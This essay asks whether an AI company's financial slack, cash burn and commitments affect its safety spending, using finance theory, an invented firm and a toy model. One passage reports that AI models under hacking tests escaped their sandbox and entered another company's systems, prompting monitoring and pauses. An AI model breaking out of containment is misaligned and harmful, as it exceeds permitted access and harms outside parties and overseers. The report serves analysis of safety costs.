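# Financial slack, cash reserves and cash burn as conditions for AI safety spending

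## What is financial slack, and why might it matter for AI safety?

Financial slack is the money a company has, or could readily get, beyond what it needs to meet its obligations and carry out its current plans. Management scholars have studied it since the 1960s, mostly to find out whether spare money makes companies more inventive or only more wasteful. It is now relevant to AI because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems also pay for much of the work of making those systems less dangerous. Their safety spending includes the money, staff time and compute (processing power) that go into this work, as well as the revenue they give up when they delay or restrict a model.

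People disagree about whether a company's finances affect how much it spends on safety. One view, which might be called the affordability argument, is that rich companies can afford safety and companies burning through their investors' money cannot. The opposing view, the pressure argument, is that a rich company is also in a hurry if it has invested enormous sums in AI and its shareholders are waiting for a return. The usual examples are hyperscalers and standalone labs. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft, and most people count Meta among them. Standalone labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies whose main business is building frontier AI models.

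The investor Peter Thiel made a general version of the affordability argument in *Zero to One*, his book on startups. Scott Alexander summarised it in a 2019 review on his blog, Slate Star Codex. A restaurant with dozens of similar competitors makes very little on each meal, so the owner pays the minimum wage and puts relatives to work at the till. Google isn't under this pressure, so Thiel thinks it has more room to care about its staff and its effect on the world. He writes, "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money; non-monopolists can't." Alexander added the examples of Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, research centres whose wealthy parent companies paid for early work on the transistor and the graphical user interface.

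These are famous successes, and neither concerns safety. Alexander also worried that a company without competitors loses the pressure to do its work properly, and safety work can be done badly like any other. Thiel's argument is more about market power than cash. A monopolist can count on next year's profits almost whatever it does this year, while a startup with the same bank balance cannot.

Share prices and comments from people inside the industry provide evidence for the pressure argument. In October 2026 Meta reported better revenue and adjusted earnings than analysts had expected, but it also raised the lower end of its forecast for capital spending. Its shares fell 7%, and Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, read the fall as a sign that investors were growing more worried about the cost of data centres. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), in *Analysis-AI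 investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure*, quoted a trader who gave the companies two or three years to show that AI is raising their revenue, margins and cash flow. Such a deadline could make managers reluctant to hold a product back.

In CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025), more than a dozen AI professionals described shorter development timelines and a shift towards products at the expense of research and safety checks. Alphabet was among the companies discussed, though it was not short of money. Its free cash flow that year still covered its dividends and share buybacks, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure is one reason developers continue with a technology they think could cause human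 extinction, as reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, mhdempsey expects stock market listings to make things worse, because labs that had to please their researchers while private will have to please their shareholders once listed.

That last point is a forecast. The interviews are better evidence, but they don't show how much more the same companies would have cut if they had been poor. The two arguments are also partly compatible, since a lack of money might force a company to cut safety work even if plenty of money doesn't guarantee it. They differ on what happens when an AI company gets richer. Its safety spending should rise according to the affordability argument, but may well stay the same according to the pressure argument, because the new money is already earmarked for chips and data centres.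 Testing this requires knowing how much money a company can spare, which none of the figures newspapers usually quote measure.

### Cash flow, cash burn and commitments

Halden, an invented AI company, starts the year with $20 billion in the bank. Over the year its customers pay it $30 billion, and it pays out $24 billion for salaries, electricity, rented computers and other running costs. The $6 billion difference is Halden's operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in from its operations before any investment in buildings and equipment. Halden also spends $14 billion on a new data centre and its chips. This is capital expenditure, spending on things that last for years. Operating cash flow minus capital expenditure gives free cash flow, which for Halden is minus $8 billion.

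Halden can still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years in which a company expects to use it. If Halden's data centre and chips will last seven years, only $2 billion of the $14 billion counts against this year's earnings, and the company shows a profit of $4 billion (leaving aside tax and older equipment). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America’s biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It’s risky for everyone* explained that the largest technology companies were in this position in the summer of 2026. They were profitable on paper while spending on AI infrastructure used up their cash.

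US accounting rules also do not define free cash flow, so companies calculate it differently. National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) covers 238 cash flow measures published by 205 large American companies. More than half of the measures involved a single adjustment, usually for capital spending, but some companies counted software or leased equipment as capital spending and others did not. If Halden had leased $3 billion worth of its chips instead of buying them, it could have reported free cash flow of minus $8 billion by counting the leased chips as capital spending, or minus $5 billion by leaving them out.

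Free cash flow also differs from the amount managers are free to spend, because many companies have debt payments and other unavoidable bills that it leaves out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's staff warn companies not to imply that the two are the same, in guidance that Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow* reproduces. If Halden had also repaid a $2 billion loan, its free cash flow would still have been minus $8 billion, but its bank balance would have dropped by $10 billion.

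Suppose Halden has no loan to repay and raises no new money. It ends the year with $12 billion. Its cash burn, the rate at which it uses up its cash, is $8 billion a year, or about $670 million a month. Its runway, the time until the cash runs out at that rate, is 18 months.

The same cash burn can carry very different risks. Imagine that Halden's customers had paid it only $16 billion and that it had built nothing. Its running costs of $24 billion would again have left it $8 billion down, with the same 18 months of runway. But it could no longer close the gap by halting construction of a data centre and living on its own income. NYU Stern's *The Bonfire of VC*, a set of lecture slides on cash burn, treats heavy reinvestment by a profitable company as the most benign case and a loss-making company that reinvests very little as the most dangerous. When investors stop supplying money, a company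 with discretionary spending can postpone its growth plans until they return, while one without any may not survive.

Contracts can also shorten the time a company's cash will last. Suppose Halden, the one with the data centre, has agreed to buy $10 billion of compute from a cloud provider, half of it in each of the next two years, and must pay whether or not it uses the machines. This contract, called a purchase commitment, makes no difference to this year's cash flow. Next year, if everything else stays the same, it will raise Halden's burn from $8 billion to $13 billion, and the $12 billion in the bank will last 11 months instead of 18. Real commitments can be far larger. Anthropic's prospectus shows $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

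### Available, recoverable and potential slack

Definitions of financial slack generally take in more than cash. Gruener and Raastad, in *Financial Slack and Firm Performance During an Economic Downturn*, for instance, include a company's capacity to borrow. The most common division goes back to the management scholars Bourgeois and Singh, and Marlin (2014), in *Industry Influences On Organizational Slack*, sets it out along with the ways in which researchers measure each part:

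- Available slack is cash in hand. A usual measure is the current ratio, which divides what a company owns in cash and other short-term assets by what it must soon pay.
- Recoverable slack is money tied up in spending that the company could cut. Researchers estimate it from overheads, or from research and development, as a share of sales.
- Potential slack is money that the company could borrow or raise from investors. The usual measure is debt relative to equity, since a company with few debts can take on more.

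Halden has $12 billion, but its plans for next year will use $13 billion, so it has no available slack and is $1 billion short. But its managers could postpone $6 billion of construction, and its banks, let us say, would lend it $15 billion. After covering the shortfall, Halden would have $20 billion to draw on despite its negative free cash flow. Meta is a clearer case. Phillips reported that its free cash flow fell below zero in the third quarter of 2026 while it held over $82 billion in cash and securities.

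A company can also have a lot of cash and very little slack. Suppose investors now give Halden $40 billion, which brings its cash to $52 billion. Halden then replaces its old compute contract with one that costs $25 billion a year for two years. It has more than four times as much cash as before, but the contract and its ordinary burn will together use $33 billion a year, so the money will run out in about 19 months. Halden can still delay some building work, but it cannot cut the compute bill. Borrowing may also become harder, because lenders take such commitments into account. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that S&P Global Ratings now monitors debt-like contractual commitments at the biggest builders of data centres.

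*How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, a review that pools many earlier studies, contrasts slack, which a firm can easily put to another use, with committed resources. Large holdings of committed cash are also common outside AI. Denis and McKeon (2021), in *Persistent negative cash flows, staged financing, and the stockpiling of cash balances*, found that listed American companies with negative cash flow tend to sell shares, stockpile the proceeds, run them down quickly and then sell shares again. An earlier version of the work, Denis (2017), found that among the fifth of companies that spend most on research and development, cash holdings grew by 54% at those with high cash flow and by nearly 900% at those with low cash flow. When cash flow is low or negative, a large cash balance is mostly meant to cover future losses, so it is not slack that managers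 could redirect to safety.

The three kinds of slack do not always rise and fall together. Marlin compared 353 American manufacturers across six industries and found that some industries had a lot of one kind and little of another. His sample included no AI companies, but a single measure of a company's wealth will often be misleading for them too.

If researchers count research and development as recoverable slack, as one of the standard measures does, then they also count safety research, which a company could cut without stopping this month's sales. A finance director looking for savings may therefore see a safety team as slack. When money gets tight, a company with plenty of recoverable slack might protect its safety work by cutting elsewhere, or it might cut the safety work itself.

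Scholars disagree about how slack affects companies. Some argue that it protects a company against shocks and leaves room for experiments, while others argue that managers waste it or spend it on themselves. Marlin describes the findings on slack and company performance as largely equivocal. Both sides agree that slack gives managers more options, and AI safety is only one of the things they might choose to fund.

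### Slack and the race to the bottom

Slack enters arguments about AI mainly through the idea of a race to the bottom, in which competitors each give up something they would all rather keep, because any who keep it lose to those who don't. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) calls total competition "Moloch" and its complete absence "Slack", and argues that good results come from somewhere in between. Suppose Halden's engineers want three more months to test a model for safety, and the delay would cost $3 billion in sales. Halden can absorb the loss if it can borrow $15 billion. But if it has only $2 billion left and no lender, the delay would bankrupt it, so it releases the model even if every manager would prefer to wait. On this reasoning, competition is most likely to cut safety where companies cannot survive a quarter of lost sales. The argument is incomplete, because managers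 could also spend the same money on chips to race harder. Which they choose depends on what they expect to lose by waiting, a question for formal theory.

People who make the affordability argument have usually assumed that the hyperscalers have money to spare and the standalone labs don't, but this contrast partly reversed during 2026. By 王's figures, third-quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, though not at Microsoft. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its November listing raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

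## What does safety work cost an AI company?

An AI company spends money on safety when it employs researchers to study how models go wrong, gives them compute, and runs safeguards such as monitoring alongside its models. Safety work also causes delays when the company holds back a release or stops a training run, and reduces revenue when it turns customers away or blocks uses it considers dangerous. Company accounts leave out these lost sales and rarely label the other costs as safety.

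| Cost | Example | What the accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Pay and compute for a team that tests models for deception | Part of research and development, mixed with all other research |
| Running costs | Monitoring a model while it works | Part of research, or of the cost of serving customers |
| Delay | A finished model waits three months for more tests | Wages and computer rental during the wait, but not the lost sales |
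| Refused revenue | Turning away a customer who wants a model without safeguards | Nothing |

Even detailed breakdowns of AI companies' spending use broad headings. The research group Epoch AI divided the 2025 spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into compute for research, other compute, staff and the rest, with no separate line for safety. It put Anthropic's expenses at $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The Anthropic figures are approximate because they rest on press reports of the company's own projections. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, Epoch AI used their prospectuses.

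Both Chinese companies spent two and a half to three times as much on research compute as on staff. Estimating a safety team's cost from its headcount could therefore miss most of the expense.

### Safety's share of research compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that labs track how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety work took less than 6% of all Anthropic's compute. AI-driven research took about 12% of the same research and development total.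 The two shares can overlap because safety work can itself be AI-driven.

Safety's share of compute in a single week may not be representative, because an AI company's largest jobs start and stop. If Halden, the invented AI company, uses 6 units of compute on safety and 94 on other research, its safety share is 6%. If it then starts a training run that takes another 50 units, the share drops to 4%, even though safety still uses 6 units. Anthropic called its figures a snapshot and expected them to shift if the labs agreed to slow down together. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, but the July figure is its own estimate and depends on what it chose to count as safety.

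The percentage also gives a rough ceiling in dollars. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, safety's 6% would have been about $0.6 billion for the quarter.

Safety compute almost certainly cost less than this ceiling, because Anthropic also spends heavily on serving customers. According to Epoch AI, research and training took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. At that ratio, safety compute would have cost about $0.36 billion. Both estimates assume that the July week was typical of the quarter and that an hour on a chip costs the same for any kind of work. Neither includes researchers' pay or the safeguards that run on customers' requests, so the total safety budget could exceed the ceiling.

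Even at $0.6 billion, doubling Anthropic's safety compute for a quarter would have used less than 0.5% of the $131 billion in cash it held in October. Its infrastructure commitments are almost seven times that cash, but a shortage of money probably wasn't what kept safety's share of compute at 6%.

A lab with no idle machines must also take compute for safety research from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers worsens their service now without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities and the better service they would bring. Gan found that a lab should take compute only from customers if finishing the capability research would greatly improve their service, and from both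 if the improvement would be smaller. He measured losses to customers, whereas a company would consider its own lost profit. Either way, the cost of safety compute includes the value of the work it displaces, which may exceed the rent on the chips.

### Monitoring and OpenAI's 20%

The best public figure for running costs comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The figure followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing some of its models for offensive hacking skills. The models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment they were running in, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code, as Constantin (2026) recounted in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI announced stricter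 security and wider monitoring the following month.

Inference means running a model to produce output. It makes up much of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, because the model has to make attempts before a grader can score them. If the attempts in one training job use $100 million of compute, monitoring them costs about another $20 million. This overhead applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI warned that it varies substantially between workloads.

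Broadly, cheap automated checks run constantly and pass anything worrying to more expensive automated reviewers, which can alert staff. OpenAI requires this when its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities.

The 20% overhead therefore adds less than 20% to the company's total compute bill. If monitored inference made up a tenth of that bill, for example, the overhead would add about 2%.

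Anthropic's 6% is safety's share of all research compute, while OpenAI's 20% is an overhead on some of its work, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety. OpenAI's figure is also unrelated to the 20% of its compute that it pledged to safety research in 2023.

Constantin reported that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, so the company has to absorb the cost. A research team can stay the same size while the company grows, but monitoring gets more expensive with every additional hour the models work, unless the company finds a cheaper method or monitors less.

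### Pauses and refusals

Because of the same accident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then cleared jobs to resume one by one. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

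OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the accident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic was spending roughly $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure that quarter. The investigation was cheap by that standard, but the experts' estimate doesn't include the cost of the pause.

The cost of pausing a training run depends partly on whether the company can use the hardware for other work. Say Halden rents a cluster for $10 million a day and stops a training run on it for two weeks. It still owes $140 million in rent for that time. If it uses the cluster for other work worth $90 million, it loses $50 million. It also finishes its model two weeks late, and the cost of that delay depends on what its rivals do. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to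 slow down, so OpenAI could not assume that its closest competitor was waiting too. When OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, it also gave up whatever the model would have earned, which will not appear in any accounts.

Refused revenue is even harder to measure. Imagine that a drug company offers Halden $200 million a year for a model that will answer any question about dangerous viruses, and Halden declines. If Halden has no spare chips and another customer takes the same capacity at the same price, it loses nothing. If the chips stand idle, it loses $200 million minus the cost of running them. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and managers have some reason to exaggerate what their principles cost them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost", though he thinks its safety culture is still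 inadequate. That is an informed observer's judgement, and only Anthropic has the information needed to put a figure on the cost.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety work earns back its cost. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments wants the agent to follow instructions, keep data private and admit when it doesn't know something, because the bank suffers if the agent fails. Work that makes a model more reliable in these ways also makes it a better product, so the AI company can charge more for it.

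Other safety work mainly protects people who have no contract with the company. When a model refuses to help someone build a weapon, this protects the people the weapon might have hurt. Secure test environments protect other businesses, such as Hugging Face. Economists call harm to third parties an externality, and a company has little financial reason to prevent it beyond the risk of lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged reputation.

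The benefits to people outside the company could be large. In one version of Gan's model, full-speed development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51%. In another version, the same policy cuts the probability from 25% to 14%. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. But if the real reductions were similar, most of the people who benefited would never have been the lab's customers.

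Money troubles should therefore threaten some kinds of safety work more than others. In a bad year Halden would still want to pay for reliability, since customers would leave without it, but it would find research into rare catastrophes much easier to postpone.

Anthropic has told investors that safety attracts business customers, and City AM reported that it was promoting its "strongest safeguards" as it prepared to list its shares. If the claim is right, part of its safety spending works like quality control or advertising, and a company might keep paying for it without spare cash. The claim is plausible for reliability and security, where failures harm the customer. It is less convincing for safeguards against misuse by strangers, which may annoy customers by blocking harmless requests.

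When safety is a selling point, a company also benefits from a reputation for safety, which may cost less than safety itself. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement attacking the company's safety branding, which was published shortly before the listing. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

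Their criticism does not refute what Anthropic told investors, because a brand can attract customers whether or not it is deserved. Testing the claim would require two models of equal ability and price, one of them safer, and a record of which one businesses chose. In practice, models differ in many ways, so a customer who picks Anthropic may prefer its coding tools.

### Why estimates disagree

Testing whether richer companies spend more on safety requires figures that mean the same thing at each company, but a single company can truthfully report several different figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a disclosure that an AI company might publish. Capability research takes 64% of the compute, other research such as safety takes 4%, and classifiers, which are automated safety filters, take another 4%. Most of the rest serves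 customers or sits idle. This company could say that it devotes 4% of its compute to safety research. It could also say 6%, by counting only research compute in the total, or 8%, by adding the classifiers to the safety research and dividing by all its compute.

*Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page, puts safety at 5–8% of Anthropic's costs and 1–3% of its competitors'. Neither range can be traced to a disclosure by the companies. The first range does not confirm Anthropic's own figure of 6%, because it is a share of all costs, including salaries, while Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute. The comparison with competitors would be directly relevant to whether a company's finances affect its safety spending, but without a source it is only a guess.

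Even with good data, it is hard to define what counts as safety work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) drafts a definition of capabilities work for rules that would limit how much compute companies use for it. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little, partly because companies could relabel their work to escape the limit. They also concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to be perfect.

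In August, OpenAI listed better reward models, the systems that score a model's behaviour during training, among its alignment measures, but they may well make its models more useful too. A strict auditor could classify the work as capabilities research, which would lower the company's safety share without changing anything it does. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests having auditors enforce publication of the research, so that they would not have to tell safety progress from capability progress.

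Independent checks would help. Anthropic argues that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Auditors can count chips and the hours they run, but they also need to know what the chips were doing, which companies prefer to keep secret.

The independent evaluator METR had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. A lab could raise the same objection to an audit of its safety compute, because a full account of what its machines are doing would also reveal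 its research projects.

Even after a perfect audit, one would still have to choose whether to judge a company's safety spending by its amount or by its share of the total. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's research compute quadrupled while its safety compute doubled, safety's share would fall from 6% to 3%. The share is the better measure if more powerful models need proportionally more safety work, and the amount is better if the same tests and methods work for models of any size.

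## In theory, when does spare money protect safety spending?

Corporate finance theory starts from an idealised case in which a company's bank balance does not affect what it spends on safety or anything else. Spare money can protect safety work only where real companies depart from that case. Several such departures exist, and some make a rich company more careful while others make it less careful.

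### The case where finance makes no difference

Modigliani and Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, proposed judging every investment by a single test, whether the project and the way the company pays for it together raise the market value of the company's shares. They became famous for showing that, with perfect markets, no taxes and no bankruptcy costs, a company is worth the same however it divides its funding between loans and shares. The trade magazine *CFO* drew the lesson that companies should look for valuable investments first and worry about paying for them later.

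Suppose Halden, the invented AI company, could spend $1 billion on tests that would save it an average of $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. It runs the tests even if it has no cash, because it can sell $1 billion of new shares to investors who can see that the tests are worth twice their price. Halden therefore spends the same amount on safety however much cash it has, though that may still be much less than the public would like.

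The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why this fails in practice. Modigliani and Miller assumed that how a company raises money doesn't affect what its business will earn. But heavy debt makes bankruptcy more likely, and bankruptcy uses up money. That cost may be modest. Jensen and Meckling cite a study of 11 railway bankruptcies that put it at an average of 2.5% of the company's value three years earlier. They thought conflicts of interest mattered more. Managers and owners don't always want what their investors want, so investors pay less for their stake, attach conditions or refuse to invest.

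Investors are likely to be especially wary of paying for safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending pays off slowly, and that its benefits are hard to measure because serious accidents are rare. Halden can show investors signed customer contracts for its next data centre, but it can't show them which accidents its safety work has prevented. That work may therefore depend on money Halden already has.

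### Slack as a cushion

Management scholars reached a similar conclusion by looking inside companies. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who each want something from it. Slack is whatever the company has beyond the minimum it must pay to keep them all from leaving. In good years they get more than this minimum, and in bad years the company can cut some of the extra without losing anyone. In 1981, L. J. Bourgeois called slack a cushion that helps an organisation adapt to pressure from inside or outside.

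Spare money also lets a company fund competing requests without deciding which matters more. If Halden has $1 billion to spare and its safety and product teams each want $500 million, it can fund both. But the safety team's position is weaker than it looks, because the team has never had to justify its funding over the product team's and may fail to do so when money runs short.

Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves applied this reasoning to corporate responsibility in 1997. They argued that financially healthy companies can afford to treat their workers, neighbours and environment better, and found that good financial results tended to precede good ratings for social performance. They also found that good social ratings tended to precede good financial results, which they attributed to good management. Competent managers might produce both the profits and the good behaviour, in which case giving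 a badly run company more money would not improve its behaviour.

### A small model of safety spending

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Halden is deciding how much to spend on safety. If it spends nothing, it has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and each $1.4 billion it spends halves that chance. An accident would cost Halden $100 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and would cost outsiders another $900 billion that Halden would never have to pay.

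Halden spends s billion dollars on safety, and the probability of an accident is p(s) = p0·exp(−ks), with p0 = 0.1 and k = 0.5. An accident causes a loss of L = 100 to Halden and X = 900 to outsiders. The shadow price of cash, m, is the value beyond the dollar itself that Halden puts on one more dollar in hand. If Halden can borrow as much as it likes on fair terms, m is zero. If nobody will lend to it and it has to turn down projects that would return $2 for every $1 invested, m is 1, because each dollar it spends on safety costs it $2 of value elsewhere.

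Halden chooses s to make (1 + m)s + p(s)L as small as possible. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves only as much as it costs, which gives

s = ln(k·p0·L / (1 + m)) / k.

To find the best amount for society as a whole, replace L with L + X and set m to zero.

| | Loss taken into account | Shadow price of cash | Safety spending | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, short of cash | $100 billion | 1 | $1.8 billion | 4% |
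| Halden, with cash to spare | $100 billion | 0 | $3.2 billion | 2% |
| Best for society | $1,000 billion | 0 | $7.8 billion | 0.2% |

Spare cash here halves the chance of an accident and cuts the average harm to everyone from $40 billion to $20 billion. But it closes less than a quarter of the gap between what Halden was spending on safety and what would be best for society. Another $100 billion would not raise Halden's safety spending above $3.2 billion, because one more dollar of safety would save Halden less than a dollar, even though it would save Halden and outsiders together almost $10.

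Spending depends on L divided by 1 + m, so on these numbers doubling Halden's own loss has the same effect as ending its cash shortage. A fairly weak liability law, one that made Halden pay $100 billion of the outsiders' losses (one ninth of the total), would be enough to do this.

The shadow price of cash depends on a company's slack, not on its bank balance or free cash flow alone. It is probably near zero at Meta, even though Meta's free cash flow is negative, and can be high at a company that has committed its cash to data centres and can't easily raise more. The affordability and pressure arguments may therefore describe the same thing. They differ on which companies have a high shadow price and how much of the shortfall in safety it causes.

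The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that Halden knows exactly how dangerous its AI systems are, that safety never delays a product, and that the company can always pay its $100 billion if something goes wrong.

### Companies with little to lose

A court can't collect more than a company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were only $30,000. Lawyers call people and companies in this position judgment-proof. Their limited assets affect whether they take on a dangerous activity as well as how carefully they do it. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million of assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than the $100 million.

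Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell proved that a company takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and that above this level its care rises with its assets. The model shows the same pattern if a new law makes Halden responsible for the full $1,000 billion and Halden has no shortage of cash. Halden spends nothing on safety if it is worth $20 billion or less, $1.8 billion if it is worth $50 billion, and $3.2 billion if it is worth $100 billion. It spends the full $7.8 billion only if it is worth $1,000 billion.

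A company worth $50 billion with plenty of cash therefore spends as much on safety as the earlier Halden, which had $100 billion to lose but was short of cash. An outsider who saw only the safety budgets could not tell which company had less to lose and which was short of cash.

The type of liability law also matters. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Shavell showed that companies start to comply with this rule while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might cause, because compliance removes their liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. In the model, if the law sets proper care at $7.8 billion, Halden complies once it is worth about $370 billion. The rule works only if a court can judge what proper care would have been, which is hard with a new technology.

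Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, so that person has little reason to buy it. Governments can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules may make companies more careful but may also keep out some that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance can even make a company less careful if the insurer can't see how careful it is, since the company no longer has its own money at stake. An insurer of AI companies would face the same secrecy as an auditor of their compute.

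Debt gives a company another reason to take risks. Jensen and Meckling imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a company and borrows $100 million, and compared this to playing poker with borrowed money. The entrepreneur would be drawn to projects with a small chance of a large payoff, because the lenders would bear most of the losses while the entrepreneur kept most of the gains.

Suppose Halden is in financial trouble. It is worth $10 billion and owes $9 billion, so its owners' stake is worth $1 billion. It could release a new model without testing it. Half the time the model succeeds and Halden is worth $16 billion, and half the time it causes a disaster and Halden is worth nothing. On average the release reduces Halden's value from $10 billion to $8 billion. But the owners' average share rises from $1 billion to $3.5 billion, while the lenders' falls from $9 billion to $4.5 billion,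 so the owners should want to release it.

Halden's owners would also turn down safety work that is worth more than it costs. Say Halden faces a 20% chance of an accident that would wipe it out, and the owners could remove the danger by putting in another $1 billion. That would save $2 billion on average, but $1.8 billion would go to the lenders and only $0.2 billion to the owners. Jensen and Meckling credit the economist Stewart Myers with the point that companies in debt may refuse profitable projects because their lenders would get the benefit.

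Lenders can anticipate this and charge more, or write rules into the loan about what the company may do. Jensen and Meckling thought it almost impossible to write rules that covered every decision, unless the lenders ran the company themselves. Purchase commitments might create the same temptation, since a cloud provider also loses money if a customer goes bankrupt. But neither example would work if Halden were worth $100 billion and owed $9 billion, because its owners would have $91 billion of their own to lose.

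A company that expects to fail also has less reason to protect its reputation. Suppose Halden can save $1 billion this year by skimping on tests, but will lose $4 billion of business in later years when customers find out. If it has an 80% chance of surviving that long, its expected loss is $3.2 billion, which is more than it saves, but at a 20% chance the expected loss falls to $0.8 billion and skimping becomes profitable.

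*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed that debt can make it harder for a company to convince customers that it will keep quality high. An exception is a company whose assets would sell for a good price in liquidation. An owner without debts could cut quality, keep the savings and then sell the buildings and machines. Cutting quality is less attractive if lenders have first claim on the proceeds of that sale. These results apply only to safety that customers pay for.

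### Spare money and the urge to grow

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave a reason to think that wealth may harm safety, whereas everything so far suggests that it helps or has no effect. He argued that managers with spare cash would rather spend it on expanding the company than return it to shareholders, because a bigger company gives them more power, higher pay and more senior jobs to hand out. If they returned the money, they would also have to ask investors for more when they next had a big project, and answer questions about it.

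Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies took in enormous sums while demand for oil was falling. They kept looking for more oil instead of shrinking, even though estimates of the value of what they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as a retailer (Mobil) and an office equipment maker (Exxon). Jensen counted such purchases among the least successful of the decade.

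Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs, which differs from the figure that companies publish. A hyperscaler that spends all its money on data centres will publish a free cash flow of zero or less. If half of those data centres never earn back their cost, the company had plenty of free cash in Jensen's sense and wasted it.

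If Jensen is right, an AI company's spare money will tend to go into chips, acquisitions and larger models before safety. His remedy was debt, because managers who must make repayments have less to waste. But debt also gives owners a reason to gamble, which is the danger with companies that have little to lose. Jensen accepted that debt has drawbacks, and he also thought its discipline mattered less for fast-growing companies without free cash flow, because they have to keep going back to investors who examine their plans. That description fits a standalone lab better than a mature technology company.

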